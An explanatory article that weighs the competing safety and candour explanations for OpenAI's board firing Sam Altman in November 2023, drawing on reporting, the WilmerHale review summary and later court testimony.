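# Why OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023: the safety and candour explanations

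## OpenAI's board and the five days of November 2023

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. On Friday 17 November 2023 its board of directors fired Sam Altman, its co-founder and chief executive, and late the following Tuesday the two sides agreed on his return. Of the four directors who had voted him out, one kept his seat. The board's only public explanation was that Altman had not been candid with it, and it gave no example. People still disagree about why the directors acted. Some think they feared where Altman was taking a dangerous technology, and others think they could no longer believe what he told them. Both explanations depend on OpenAI's unusual corporate structure.

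### A charity in charge of a company

OpenAI's small board could dismiss the head of a company worth tens of billions of dollars without consulting investors because OpenAI was a charity that controlled a business. Altman, Elon Musk and others had founded it in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can do, benefits all of humanity.

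Within a few years OpenAI's leaders decided that they needed billions of dollars for computing power, and that no existing legal form would let them raise it and still put the mission first, so they created a "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP. As OpenAI (2019) described it, the company could pay investors and employees a return up to a fixed cap, and everything above that would belong to the nonprofit. The first round of investors could receive at most 100 times their investment. The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at any one time, and those who did could not vote on matters where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict. All investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the mission came first, even if they lost everything they had put in.

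The legal entities had multiplied by 2023, but the order of priorities had not changed. On the first page of OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), the contract for one of the linked companies, a notice warns members that the company "may never make a profit" and has no obligation to. A structure map that Fortune (2023) reviewed gave the nonprofit full governance rights over the holding company in which employees, Microsoft and venture capital firms had their shares. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion. It had no seat on the board, and neither did any other major investor, which MacLellan (2023), in *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps*, contrasted with the usual practice at private companies. (The arrangement has since gone. In October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the business became a public benefit corporation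 in which the nonprofit holds 26% and still appoints the directors.)

The directors of an ordinary company run it for the benefit of its shareholders, but directors of a nonprofit owe their duty to its charitable mission. *Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) points out that this holds even when the mission is as vague as developing technology for humanity's benefit. OpenAI's charter, the statement of principles that binds the company, also declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act in someone else's interest. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) thought that such language, together with the layered structure, may have complicated the directors' duty of loyalty when they made their decision about Altman. Still, if the directors believed that the mission required a new chief executive,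 the investors' losses were not a sufficient reason to keep the old one.

### Six directors, four votes

Three of the six directors in November 2023 were co-founders who worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were independent directors, who did not work there. Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur and a scientist at the RAND Corporation, and Helen Toner directed strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

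The board had once been larger. Loeber records in *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* that Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman, joined in May 2021 and Toner in September. Holden Karnofsky left that autumn because his wife was helping to start Anthropic, a competitor. Going by those dates, the board then had nine members, so a majority was five. The investor Reid Hoffman, the venture capitalist Shivon Zilis and Hurd later resigned, and nobody had replaced them by November 2023. That left six directors, so a majority was four. Altman and Brockman were not going to vote for their own removal, so the three independent directors needed Sutskever's vote, which he gave them.

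The procedure also mattered, because OpenAI's bylaws set different rules for removing directors and dismissing officers. The bylaws, adopted in January 2016, are public because the nonprofit had to file them in California with its *Initial Registration Form* (2017). They gave the directors two roles. As the nonprofit's "members", the directors elected and removed directors, and a majority could do this by written consent, without a meeting, warning to the others or a stated cause. As the board, they appointed and dismissed officers such as the chief executive. They could also do this without cause, but only at a meeting with 48 hours' notice to every director or by unanimous written consent.

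Under the two rules together, four directors could first have acted as members to remove Altman and Brockman from the board. As the whole remaining board, the four could then immediately have dismissed Altman as chief executive by unanimous written consent. This is a reading of the 2016 text, and the directors may have done it differently. OpenAI had also probably amended the text by 2019, because it listed eight directors that year and the 2016 version capped the board at seven.

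### Friday to Tuesday

According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, the board voted on Thursday 16 November to fire Altman and to make Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Murati found out that night. Altman, who had spent part of the day on stage at an Asia-Pacific business summit, got only a text from Sutskever asking to talk at noon on Friday. (Sutskever had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo on Altman's conduct earlier that autumn.)

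The best early record of what came next is a post by Brockman, reprinted in full in Axios' *How Sam Altman's ouster went down, according to OpenAI's ex-president* (2023). At noon, Altman joined a video call with every director except Brockman. Sutskever told him he was fired and that the news would be public very soon. At 12:19 Sutskever texted Brockman, and at 12:23 he sent him a link to a second call. On that call, Brockman learned that he would lose his board seat but keep his job because he was "vital to the company". OpenAI published its announcement at around the same time. Microsoft, its largest backer, learned the news about a minute before everybody else.

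OpenAI (2023) announced that the board had removed Altman after a "deliberative review process", which concluded that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The directors said this had hindered them in carrying out their responsibilities and that they no longer had confidence in his leadership. The announcement's case against Altman was two sentences long, shorter than its praise for Murati. The directors also restated the mission, thanked Altman for his part in founding OpenAI, and noted that the independent directors held no equity. O'Brien (2023) reported in *OpenAI's ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman* that OpenAI declined to answer when reporters asked what Altman had been less than candid about. Brockman quit within hours, and three senior researchers followed him.

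In a message to staff over the weekend, quoted by MacLellan, the company denied that the firing was a response to "malfeasance or anything related to our financial, business, safety, or security/privacy practices" and attributed it to a "breakdown in communications" between Altman and the board. The staff still had no example of what Altman had concealed or misstated. Meanwhile, investors were pressing for his return, and by Sunday he and Brockman were back at OpenAI's offices to negotiate.

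Those talks failed. On Sunday night the board appointed Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch, to replace Murati as interim chief. He was the third person to run OpenAI in three days. On Friday Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had affirmed his commitment to "Mira and the team". Nadella (2023) then announced, in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*, that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft, with colleagues, to lead a new AI research group. He posted the news just before three on Monday morning, New York time.

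On Monday, OpenAI's employees threatened in an open letter to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. "Your actions have made it obvious that you are incapable of overseeing OpenAI," they wrote, as quoted in the Sun Journal. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) put the number of signatures at 747 of 770 employees by the end of the day; other reports have 745. Murati and Sutskever both signed. Sutskever had told Altman he was fired three days earlier, and now apologised publicly for his part in it. That left D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner as the only directors holding out. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Murati and other executives told the directors at one meeting during these days that they would quit unless the directors explained the firing or resigned within half an hour.

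The employees also had money at stake, so the figure of about 97% may not reflect only their opinion of Altman. Fortune (2023) had reported in October that OpenAI was negotiating a sale of existing employees' shares at a valuation of $86 billion. The sale, led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, was in its final stages when the board acted, and *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* (Clark, Holmes and Victor) reported that it was now in doubt. After Altman's reinstatement, the sale was back on. *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* (Heeter and Clark) put its size at up to $1 billion of stock, possibly more. Divided evenly among 770 people, $1 billion comes to about $1.3 million each. This is only a rough guide to scale, because holdings were surely not even and some of the sellers may have been outside investors.

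An employee could therefore have signed because they trusted Altman, were angry at how the board had behaved, did not want to stay behind as colleagues left, or had a large payment that depended on it. The number of signatures does not show how common each motive was. Most signatories also could not have weighed the board's evidence against Altman, because the board had not shown it to them.

Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return as chief executive under a new board of three. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce who had also chaired Twitter's board, became chair. Larry Summers, the former US Treasury secretary, joined, and D'Angelo stayed on. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs but not to the board. In messages later published as *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI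 has a new initial board*, Altman and Taylor told staff that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer and that the board would oversee an independent review of the events. Altman wrote that OpenAI had not lost a single employee. He also thanked Microsoft for being ready to take everyone in "if we couldn't achieve our primary goal", which suggests that he regarded the move there as a fallback.

### What filled the silence

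The old board never elaborated during these events. It had "refused to give specific reasons", according to PBS's *Sam Altman reinstated as OpenAI CEO with new board*, so reporters, investors and OpenAI's own staff were left to offer their own explanations.

The first explanations drew on an existing dispute in the AI industry. Fortune (2023) reported on Saturday that one leading early theory tied the firing to a split between "accelerationists" and "doomers". Accelerationists think developers should build and release AI as fast as possible, while "doomer" is an unfriendly name for someone who thinks AI could end in catastrophe. The discussion soon included effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do the most good they can by using evidence and reasoning. Many of them prioritize the risks of advanced AI. By Monday, OPB's *Ousted OpenAI leader Sam Altman joins Microsoft* (2023)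 was attributing the firing to an "apparent rift" over how to balance safety against the public release of powerful new tools.

Other people took the board's one complaint at face value and asked what Altman had told the directors and whether it was true. The two lines of inquiry overlap on several subjects, including the Deployment Safety Board, an internal body that reviewed OpenAI's models for risk before release and appears in later accounts of the firing.

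The *safety explanation* is that the board fired Altman mainly over AI risk, the speed of product releases and the commercialization of OpenAI's work. The *candour explanation* is that the board fired him mainly because it could not trust what he told it.

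## The first explanation: AI safety against commercial speed

The safety explanation emerged within days of the firing and found support both among people appalled by the board's decision and among people who regretted its reversal. Vinod Khosla, the first venture capitalist to invest in OpenAI, blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'" in an opinion piece for The Information and warned that they could have set back a technology that promised free doctors for everyone. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Effective Altruism Contributed To The Fiasco At OpenAI* traced the board's worries about safety to the movement's influence in Silicon Valley. The Daily Beast's *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI's Sam Altman Firing Fiasco* argued that the firing made sense only once you understood that everyone behind it thought superintelligent AI might wipe out humanity. Scientific American's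 *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* lamented the outcome but described a similar conflict, calling Altman's return a victory for "effective accelerationists".

The most detailed version of this explanation came from Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel, who interviewed ten current and former employees for The Atlantic. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) wrote on his blog that their article "strongly supports the theory" that the firing grew out of a conflict between releasing products quickly and being cautious.

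Hao explained the theory in an interview with Hendrix (2023), in *The Saga at OpenAI*. Some people had joined OpenAI because they liked building products, and others because they believed the nonprofit could "slam the brakes on the commercialization" if necessary. The success of ChatGPT, released in November 2022, deepened the division between the two groups. The first group saw how much money the technology could make, but the second saw 100 million people using it in unexpected and sometimes abusive ways, and concluded that they had been right to be afraid. Altman and Brockman, who came from startups, wanted to keep up the momentum, while Sutskever increasingly believed that superintelligence would arrive soon. According to Hao, this clash among the leaders led to the board's action.

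OpenAI's structure strengthens the theory. At least some directors thought that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and Altman was releasing products and seeking capital on a scale the founders had not imagined in 2015. If the directors thought he was moving too fast for the mission, the structure existed to let them make decisions like firing him.

But when Hendrix asked Hao whether anyone yet knew why the board had fired Altman, she answered: "We have no idea, absolutely no idea." Her sources could describe a divided company, but they could not say why the four directors had voted to fire him. An unnamed source did tell Bloomberg early on that Altman and the board had disagreed about commercialization, safety and speed, according to Silicon UK's *Shear Takes Over As OpenAI Interim Chief, Promises Independent Probe*. Boards and chief executives often disagree about important things, though,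 and most of those disagreements don't end in a firing.

### The directors and effective altruism

Fortune (2023) reported on the Monday after the firing that at least two directors, Toner and McCauley, had ties to effective altruism. Toner had discovered the movement as a student in Melbourne and worked at GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, two organizations central to it. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded both, invited her to take his seat on OpenAI's board. Shortly before the firing, however, an OpenAI spokesman had told VentureBeat that none of the directors were effective altruists.

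The effective altruist label fits D'Angelo and Sutskever much less well. The news site Semafor wrote that D'Angelo also had "deep ties" to the movement. *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?* found that nearly all the evidence for this was his connection to Dustin Moskovitz, who funds Open Philanthropy. D'Angelo had worked with Moskovitz at Facebook and sat on the board of his company Asana. On the movement's main online forum, Toner's name appeared 87 times, McCauley's 24 times and D'Angelo's not at all. Sutskever did worry about superintelligence, but so did Alan Turing and Stephen Hawking, who aren't considered effective altruists.

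Like the directors who fired him, Altman took the risks of AI seriously, at least in public. In May 2023 he and hundreds of researchers signed a statement that said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. He and the directors could still have disagreed about what that required.

Effective altruism could directly explain at most two of the four votes needed to fire Altman. D'Angelo and Sutskever must have had other reasons, though these might have included a fear of AI that did not come from the movement.

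### Quarrels before the firing

Some of the evidence for a long-running conflict dates from 2019, when Altman referred to the company's factions as "tribes" in an email to staff that The Atlantic obtained. The email shows that the division was real and that he knew about it. OpenAI had then lived with the division for four years, so something else has to explain why the board acted in November 2023.

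Sutskever's position had changed more recently. In July 2023 he formed a team to work out how to control superintelligent AI. Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Altman Ouster Was Result of Drawn-Out Tensions* (2023) reports that OpenAI reduced his responsibilities in October amid friction with Altman and Brockman, and that he later appealed to the board and won over some members, including Toner. This is closer to a motive for the firing, because Sutskever's vote was decisive.

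However, Sutskever reportedly complained about management. Altman had promoted another researcher, Jakub Pachocki, and Sutskever told the directors that this fitted a pattern of setting employees against each other and promising the same responsibilities to two people. The timing doesn't quite fit this explanation either. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he later testified he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year before the vote, so the October changes may have added to his grievances but did not start them.

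On 6 November, at OpenAI's first developer conference, Altman announced a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, and a way for customers to build their own versions of ChatGPT. The journalists Kara Swisher and Alex Heath described the conference as the point at which opposition to his commercial strategy reached a crisis point. It took place eleven days before the firing, but one of Bloomberg's sources said that directors had begun to discuss removing Altman earlier in the autumn, probably before the conference.

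Altman was also raising money for other ventures. He wanted billions of dollars from Middle Eastern sovereign wealth funds for a chip company that would compete with Nvidia, and he was seeking investment from SoftBank's Masayoshi Son for a hardware device to be developed with Jony Ive, the former Apple designer. More chips would probably mean faster progress in AI, so a director who worried about speed had a reason to object. But Sutskever and his allies reportedly objected because they thought Altman was exploiting OpenAI's name, which is a complaint about conflicts of interest rather than AI safety.

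### The Q* letter

On 22 November, just after the deal for Altman's return, Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) reported that several researchers had written to warn the directors that a discovery could threaten humanity. The discovery concerned a project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star"), which could reportedly solve mathematics problems at about the level of a grade-school pupil. Some people at OpenAI thought it might be a breakthrough towards superintelligence.

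Two people told Reuters that the letter was one item in a longer list of the board's grievances, which also included a worry about commercializing advances before understanding their consequences. If they were right, their account is better evidence than any about factions, because it links the board's own safety concern to the decision to fire Altman.

The report now looks doubtful, though. Reuters had not seen the letter, and the researchers who supposedly wrote it did not respond to questions. One source said that Murati had told employees about it, but an OpenAI spokesperson said she had only told them what the media were about to report and had not commented on its accuracy. A person familiar with the matter told The Verge, as 9to5Mac noted, that the board had never received such a letter and that research progress had played no part in the firing.

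The sources are anonymous and contradict each other, so they don't settle whether a letter existed. Q* itself was real, but Sutskever was both OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, so the board probably would not have needed a letter to learn about a major result in his field.

### What the early denials ruled out

Shear, the second interim chief executive, asked the directors why they had fired Altman before he took the job. In a post that Axios' *OpenAI board names a new interim CEO* (2023) reprinted in full, he wrote that the board "did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety" and that its reasoning was "completely different". He added that he would not have taken the job without the board's support for commercializing OpenAI's models.

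Some readers pointed to the word "specific" and suggested that a general dispute over safety, rather than any single one, had caused the firing. The wording allows that reading, though "completely different" counts against it. The remark about commercialization is a bigger problem for the safety explanation, because directors who had just fired one chief executive for selling products too eagerly were unlikely to promise his successor that he could keep doing so. Shear also had no obvious reason to hide a safety motive, since he had publicly supported slowing down work on advanced AI.

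His statement is still the closest thing to direct evidence from that week, although he had a frightened staff to reassure and was passing on what the directors had told him. Bloomberg reported at the time that he had not managed to get their detailed reasoning in writing.

The internal memo that ruled out "malfeasance" and any problem with safety practices is weaker evidence against this explanation. Bloomberg identifies its author as Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, who had no vote on the board. Directors can also believe that a company is moving too fast even when its safety practices are in order.

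After she left the board, Toner rejected that possibility, writing, "We were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). OpenAI also ruled out safety as the cause in its March 2024 summary of the WilmerHale review.

### Anthropic, and a remark about the mission

The board's approach to Anthropic in the days after the vote is further evidence for this explanation. Former OpenAI researchers had founded Anthropic in 2021, and it presented itself as the more cautious company. Palazzolo broke the story on 20 November in *OpenAI's Board Approached Anthropic About Merger*. *OpenAI's board approached Anthropic CEO about top job and merger* (Reuters, 2023) reports that the directors asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to replace Altman and raised the possibility of combining the companies, and that he declined both.

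Sutskever added details in October 2025, in a deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He recalled a call that weekend between the directors and Anthropic's leaders, including Amodei and his sister Daniela, about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He did not know which side had made the first contact. Anthropic was excited but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended very quickly. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea, but he remembered the other directors as much more supportive, and Toner as the most supportive. Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition* quotes a post in which Toner denied arranging the call and disagreed that the other directors had favoured a merger.

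The approach to Anthropic is some evidence of whom the directors would have trusted with OpenAI, but it doesn't establish why they had stopped trusting Altman. Anthropic was the obvious choice if they wanted to hand OpenAI to a more cautious company, but they also needed a new chief executive quickly. They reportedly offered the job to Nat Friedman, who had run GitHub, and Alex Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI. Neither was a leading advocate of slowing down AI.

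The researchers who left OpenAI to start Anthropic had first gone to the board to try to have Altman removed, according to a New York Times passage that Willison quotes. The similarity to 2023 suggests a connection, but Sutskever had not been on their side. When asked in his deposition about Amodei's earlier demands, which included running all of OpenAI's research, he said Altman should have rejected them outright.

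The other piece of evidence is a remark by Toner. Sutskever testified that OpenAI's executives told the directors in a meeting that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. He recalled Toner replying to the effect that it would be consistent, though he thought she had put it even more directly. He said one could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that these were "definitely" not them.

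Critics of the board took the remark as proof that a zealot was willing to destroy the company. Toner later told The Wall Street Journal that the directors had been under pressure from a lawyer who said they would breach their duties if OpenAI fell apart. Her remark had some merit, given the directors' duty to the mission. It shows how much she was prepared to lose rather than reverse the decision, but she could have held the same view whether the original problem was recklessness or dishonesty.

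### The dispute over Toner's paper

One episode before the firing involved AI safety, commercial interests and the question of whether Altman told directors the truth. In October 2023 Toner and two colleagues, Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels, published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper about how governments can tell whether others mean what they say about AI. According to a summary by CSET, Toner's research centre at Georgetown, its central idea is the "costly signal", a statement or action that will hurt the sender if they fail to follow through. Such a signal is more credible than a promise the sender can break without consequence.

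The paper applied this idea to military AI, to governments' commitments to democratic values and to the release of large language models. The last case study contrasted OpenAI with Anthropic, which had held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released a similarly capable product. The paper described the delay as a credible sign that Anthropic cared about safety, because waiting meant giving up the advantages of being first. It said Anthropic had avoided the "frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur". It also listed criticisms of OpenAI over copyright, the working conditions of people who labelled its data, and "jailbreaks", tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules.

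Altman objected to the paper. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, was investigating OpenAI, and one of Bloomberg's sources said Altman feared that criticism from a director would make the regulator suspect deeper problems. Toner defended the paper as academic work but told the board she wished she had phrased parts of it better. Altman was not satisfied, and wrote in an email to colleagues, quoted by The Week's *Who is Helen Toner?* (2023), that "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight."

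Altman's concern was reasonable, because Toner, a director, had publicly praised a competitor's safety record at OpenAI's expense during a federal investigation. Sutskever agreed. He testified that publishing the paper was "not far from obviously inappropriate", that he had discussed with Altman whether Toner should leave the board, and that he had supported her leaving at least at one point.

The directors objected to how Altman tried to remove Toner. Bloomberg reported that he spoke to directors separately and, according to several people, misrepresented their views to one another. One person said he told some of them that McCauley had said, "Helen's obviously got to go". McCauley did not accept that account of her views. The directors saw the conversations as part of a pattern of manipulation. An OpenAI spokesperson said that this version "significantly differs from Sam's recollection".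 A person familiar with Altman's thinking told The New Yorker in December 2023 that he admitted being "ham-fisted" but denied trying to manipulate the board.

Yet Bloomberg's sources said that during the negotiations over his return, Altman offered to apologise publicly for misrepresenting some directors' views. The directors were wary because an apology for one incident could make that incident look like the whole reason for the firing. Altman apologised for something milder in March 2024. Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has 'full confidence' in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* reports that he regretted how he had handled a dispute with a former board member, almost certainly Toner, and said he could have done so "with more grace and care".

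Supporters of the safety explanation can point out that Altman tried to remove a director after she criticised OpenAI's record on safety. If he had succeeded, three of the five remaining directors would have been OpenAI executives. A board that saw itself as the last check on a dangerous technology had good reason to be alarmed by that.

But Sutskever, supposedly the leader of the cautious faction, had sided with Altman about the paper and then voted to fire him a few weeks later, so their disagreement over safety cannot have been about the paper. And the directors' reported complaint was that Altman had misled them about each other's opinions, which would have been just as serious whatever Toner's paper had been about. Two people familiar with the discussions told Time that the episode was one of several that convinced the four directors they could not supervise OpenAI if they could not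 trust Altman, and that it did not prompt the firing by itself.

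## The WilmerHale review and the former directors' account, 2024

The journalist Ronan Farrow says in *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth* that the directors who had fired Altman demanded an outside investigation before they gave up their seats. Taylor and Summers, the two new directors, formed a Special Committee to oversee the investigation. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Picks WilmerHale Lawyers for Altman Firing Investigation* (2023) reports that they interviewed several leading firms and announced on 8 December that they had chosen Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin of WilmerHale, a large American law firm. D'Angelo, the only director left from the old board, had voted to fire Altman and was not on the committee.

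The committee's neutrality is harder to judge. The employees who demanded Altman's return had named Taylor in their open letter as the kind of director they wanted. *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show*, a sceptical check of the former directors' claims, reprints the letter. But Taylor and Summers later pointed out that Toner and McCauley had also asked them to join the board. Whoever had chosen them, the two men were now responsible for a company where nearly all the staff had threatened to leave if Altman did not come back. If they had decided that he had to go, they would have been in the same position as the old board in November.

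OpenAI published a summary of the review on 8 March 2024. WilmerHale's lawyers had read more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with members of the old board, its advisers and OpenAI's executives. They looked at complaints people had brought to the old board and others they found themselves. The same day, OpenAI announced that Altman would rejoin the board and that three new directors would join it.

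OpenAI published only the summary, and it is unclear whether a longer document exists. As the review began, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle* called whether the lawyers would produce a written report a key question. Attorney-client privilege, which keeps a lawyer's advice to a client confidential, protects such investigations, and Jason de Bretteville, a lawyer who advises boards, said that companies generally do best not to publicize their findings. OpenAI's summary mentions several briefings to the Special Committee but no written report. O'Brien and Hadero, reporting for the Associated Press, wrote that OpenAI "did not release the full report", implying that one existed.

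Farrow later contrasted the board's summary with WilmerHale's investigations of Enron and WorldCom, which ran to hundreds of published pages. He said some people inside OpenAI felt things had been "covered up or deliberately not documented". The comparison is a little unfair, since Enron and WorldCom were public companies that had collapsed in accounting scandals, and OpenAI had no public shareholders. But nobody outside OpenAI can check the summary against the evidence, and the board that published it had just declared its full confidence in Altman.

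### What WilmerHale found

The review's central finding was that a "breakdown in trust" between the old board and Altman led to the firing. *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (Gerut, 2024) noted that OpenAI did not explain what had caused the breakdown. Trust can break down because one person lies or because the other becomes suspicious without good reason, and the finding fits both. It still supports the candour explanation, which is that the directors fired Altman because they didn't believe him, whether or not they were right.

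WilmerHale also concluded that the board's announcement of 17 November "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". The only specific complaint in the announcement was that Altman had not been consistently candid. The lawyers therefore accepted that the directors had given their real reason, which is different from finding that the complaint was true. "I do have doubts that was the full reason," Altman testified in May 2026, according to the Daily Journal. He added that the directors had asked him to come back the morning after they fired him. That is a fair point about how firmly they held their view, but by then they were also under heavy pressure to reverse the decision.

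WilmerHale found that the directors had not acted out of worry about the safety or security of OpenAI's products, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers and business partners. This is much better evidence about the safety explanation than Shear's post in November, because WilmerHale had interviewed members of the old board and read the documents, whereas Shear was repeating what directors had told him. If WilmerHale was right, the directors did not fire Altman to slow OpenAI down or because they thought one of its products was dangerous. The finding is less helpful in the case of a director who cared about safety and had stopped believing what Altman told her about it, because her complaint would have been about his honesty, even though it concerned safety.

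Most of the criticism in the summary is of the old directors. They had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer. They had expected the firing to ease "internal management challenges", which suggests that their reasons went somewhat beyond his honesty with the board, and they had not expected it to destabilize the company. This doesn't show that they were wrong about Altman, but it makes their judgment weaker evidence, because they never tested it against his answers. These criticisms also fit badly with the board's November announcement, which attributed the decision to a "deliberative review process".

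WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion" to dismiss Altman. This is little help in judging whether the decision was right, since OpenAI's bylaws, at least in their 2016 version, let the board dismiss a chief executive without cause. Taylor went further in speaking to reporters. O'Brien and Hadero quote him as saying that the review had concluded the old board "acted in good faith", a phrase OpenAI did not use in the summary.

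The finding people have most often overstated is that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". WilmerHale found that the board did not have to fire Altman, but left open whether it had good enough reason to. Gerut nevertheless wrote that the review had found "that the board should not have fired Altman". The Japan Times (2024) reported that Altman "was cleared of any wrongdoing that would have mandated being fired", which is closer to the original but easy to read as an acquittal.

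*An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* suggests that "mandate" probably means "legally mandate", and that law firms usually leave other judgments to their clients. Its author is not a lawyer and relied partly on ChatGPT for this, so this reading shouldn't carry much weight alone. But it fits OpenAI's summary, in which the Special Committee and the board express confidence in Altman but WilmerHale does not.

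OpenAI did not state in the summary whether Altman had told the directors the truth. The board was giving him back his seat that day, so it had strong reason to publish a finding that he had been truthful and a reason to leave out a finding that he had not. WilmerHale most likely did not clear him of dishonesty, though perhaps only because nobody had asked it to decide.

Taylor said the new board had itself "unanimously concluded" that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders. That presumably included D'Angelo, who had voted to fire Altman less than four months earlier. Either D'Angelo no longer thought the problem serious enough to disqualify Altman, or he thought firing Altman again would do more harm than keeping him.

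### Toner's interview

Toner and McCauley responded to the summary with a short joint statement, which O'Brien and Hadero quote. They said they had told WilmerHale that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight" should not be tolerated. The public still had no examples of what the two women meant.

Toner gave her account on 28 May in The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024). She said that for years Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied outright. By her account, he always had an innocent-sounding explanation for any single case, but in the end all four directors who fired him "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us". Hetzner (2024) reports in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* that she also disputed the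 speculation that a technical advance had frightened the directors. This counts against the story of the Q* letter.

Her best-known example was ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. She said the board had no advance notice and "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter". She must have meant the directors who did not work at OpenAI, since Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were also on the board.

Altman did not deny Toner's claim about the ChatGPT launch. In an interview quoted in *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show*, he said that ChatGPT had been a low-key research release, that customers had been using the underlying model, GPT-3.5, for about eight months, and that he had talked a lot with the board about release plans. Reporting by The Atlantic supports his description of the release as low-key. Many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not notice the launch, and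 in a reported staff betting pool the highest guess for the first week was 100,000 users. The evaluation concludes that Toner's claim is true but would be serious only if Altman had broken a rule or expectation set by the board, and that nobody had pointed to one.

Two former directors have since supported the claim under oath, in the May 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit. Toner testified that she was "used to the board not being ... informed about things", according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Her account had changed slightly, or at least become more detailed. Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, quoting Business Insider, reports that she first heard of ChatGPT's release after an employee asked another director whether the board knew about it. Different directors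 may have found out in different ways, but Altman did not tell them in either version.

Shivon Zilis, who was a director at the time, testified that "the entire board raised concern" about the lack of communication. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* quotes her as calling it "extreme concern". Her testimony partly answers the objection in the evaluation. She left the board before the firing, so if she is right, the directors were unhappy about the launch before they had a firing to justify. But she did not identify a rule that Altman had broken. She is also hardly a neutral witness, since she works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman* reports that she once asked Musk whether he wanted her to stay close to OpenAI's founders "to keep information flowing", and he said he did.

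The claim that the board was not told about ChatGPT's launch in advance is therefore well supported, though the failure looks worse now than it would have in November 2022, when almost nobody expected ChatGPT to matter.

Toner said Altman had not told the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies, even though he repeatedly presented himself as an independent director with "no financial interest in the company". This mattered because OpenAI had limits on directors with a financial stake.

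OpenAI had already said in February 2024 that it put the fund in Altman's name because this was the quickest way to start, that the arrangement was temporary, and that he had no personal investment or financial interest in the fund. By April he no longer owned it. According to the evaluation, OpenAI would have been taking a large risk by lying about this, because the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, was investigating at the time. The evaluation also found no public statement in which Altman denied having *any* financial interest in OpenAI. He had told a Senate hearing only that he had no equity.

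Neither point really answers Toner. Her complaint was about what Altman had told the board, possibly in private, and directors would want to know that their chief executive legally owned the company's investment fund even if he made nothing from it. Her complaint also fits a later Wall Street Journal article, which the House Oversight Committee (2026) cited in a letter asking Altman for documents. According to the article, the old directors knew little about his personal investments and could not work out how he might benefit from OpenAI's deals. The committee's letter only repeats the article, so it is not independent evidence.

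Altman did disclose some of his interests. Zilis testified that Altman and Brockman had told the board about their investments in Helion, a nuclear fusion company that OpenAI was considering a deal with. The new board tightened its conflict-of-interest policy in March 2024. If the old rules were weak, this was sensible whether or not anyone had abused them.

**Safety processes.** Altman had also, "on multiple occasions", given the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, Toner said, so they could not tell how well those processes worked or what needed to change. She gave no details, and for the next two years this was the hardest of her claims to assess. (Witnesses later described particular approvals under oath.)

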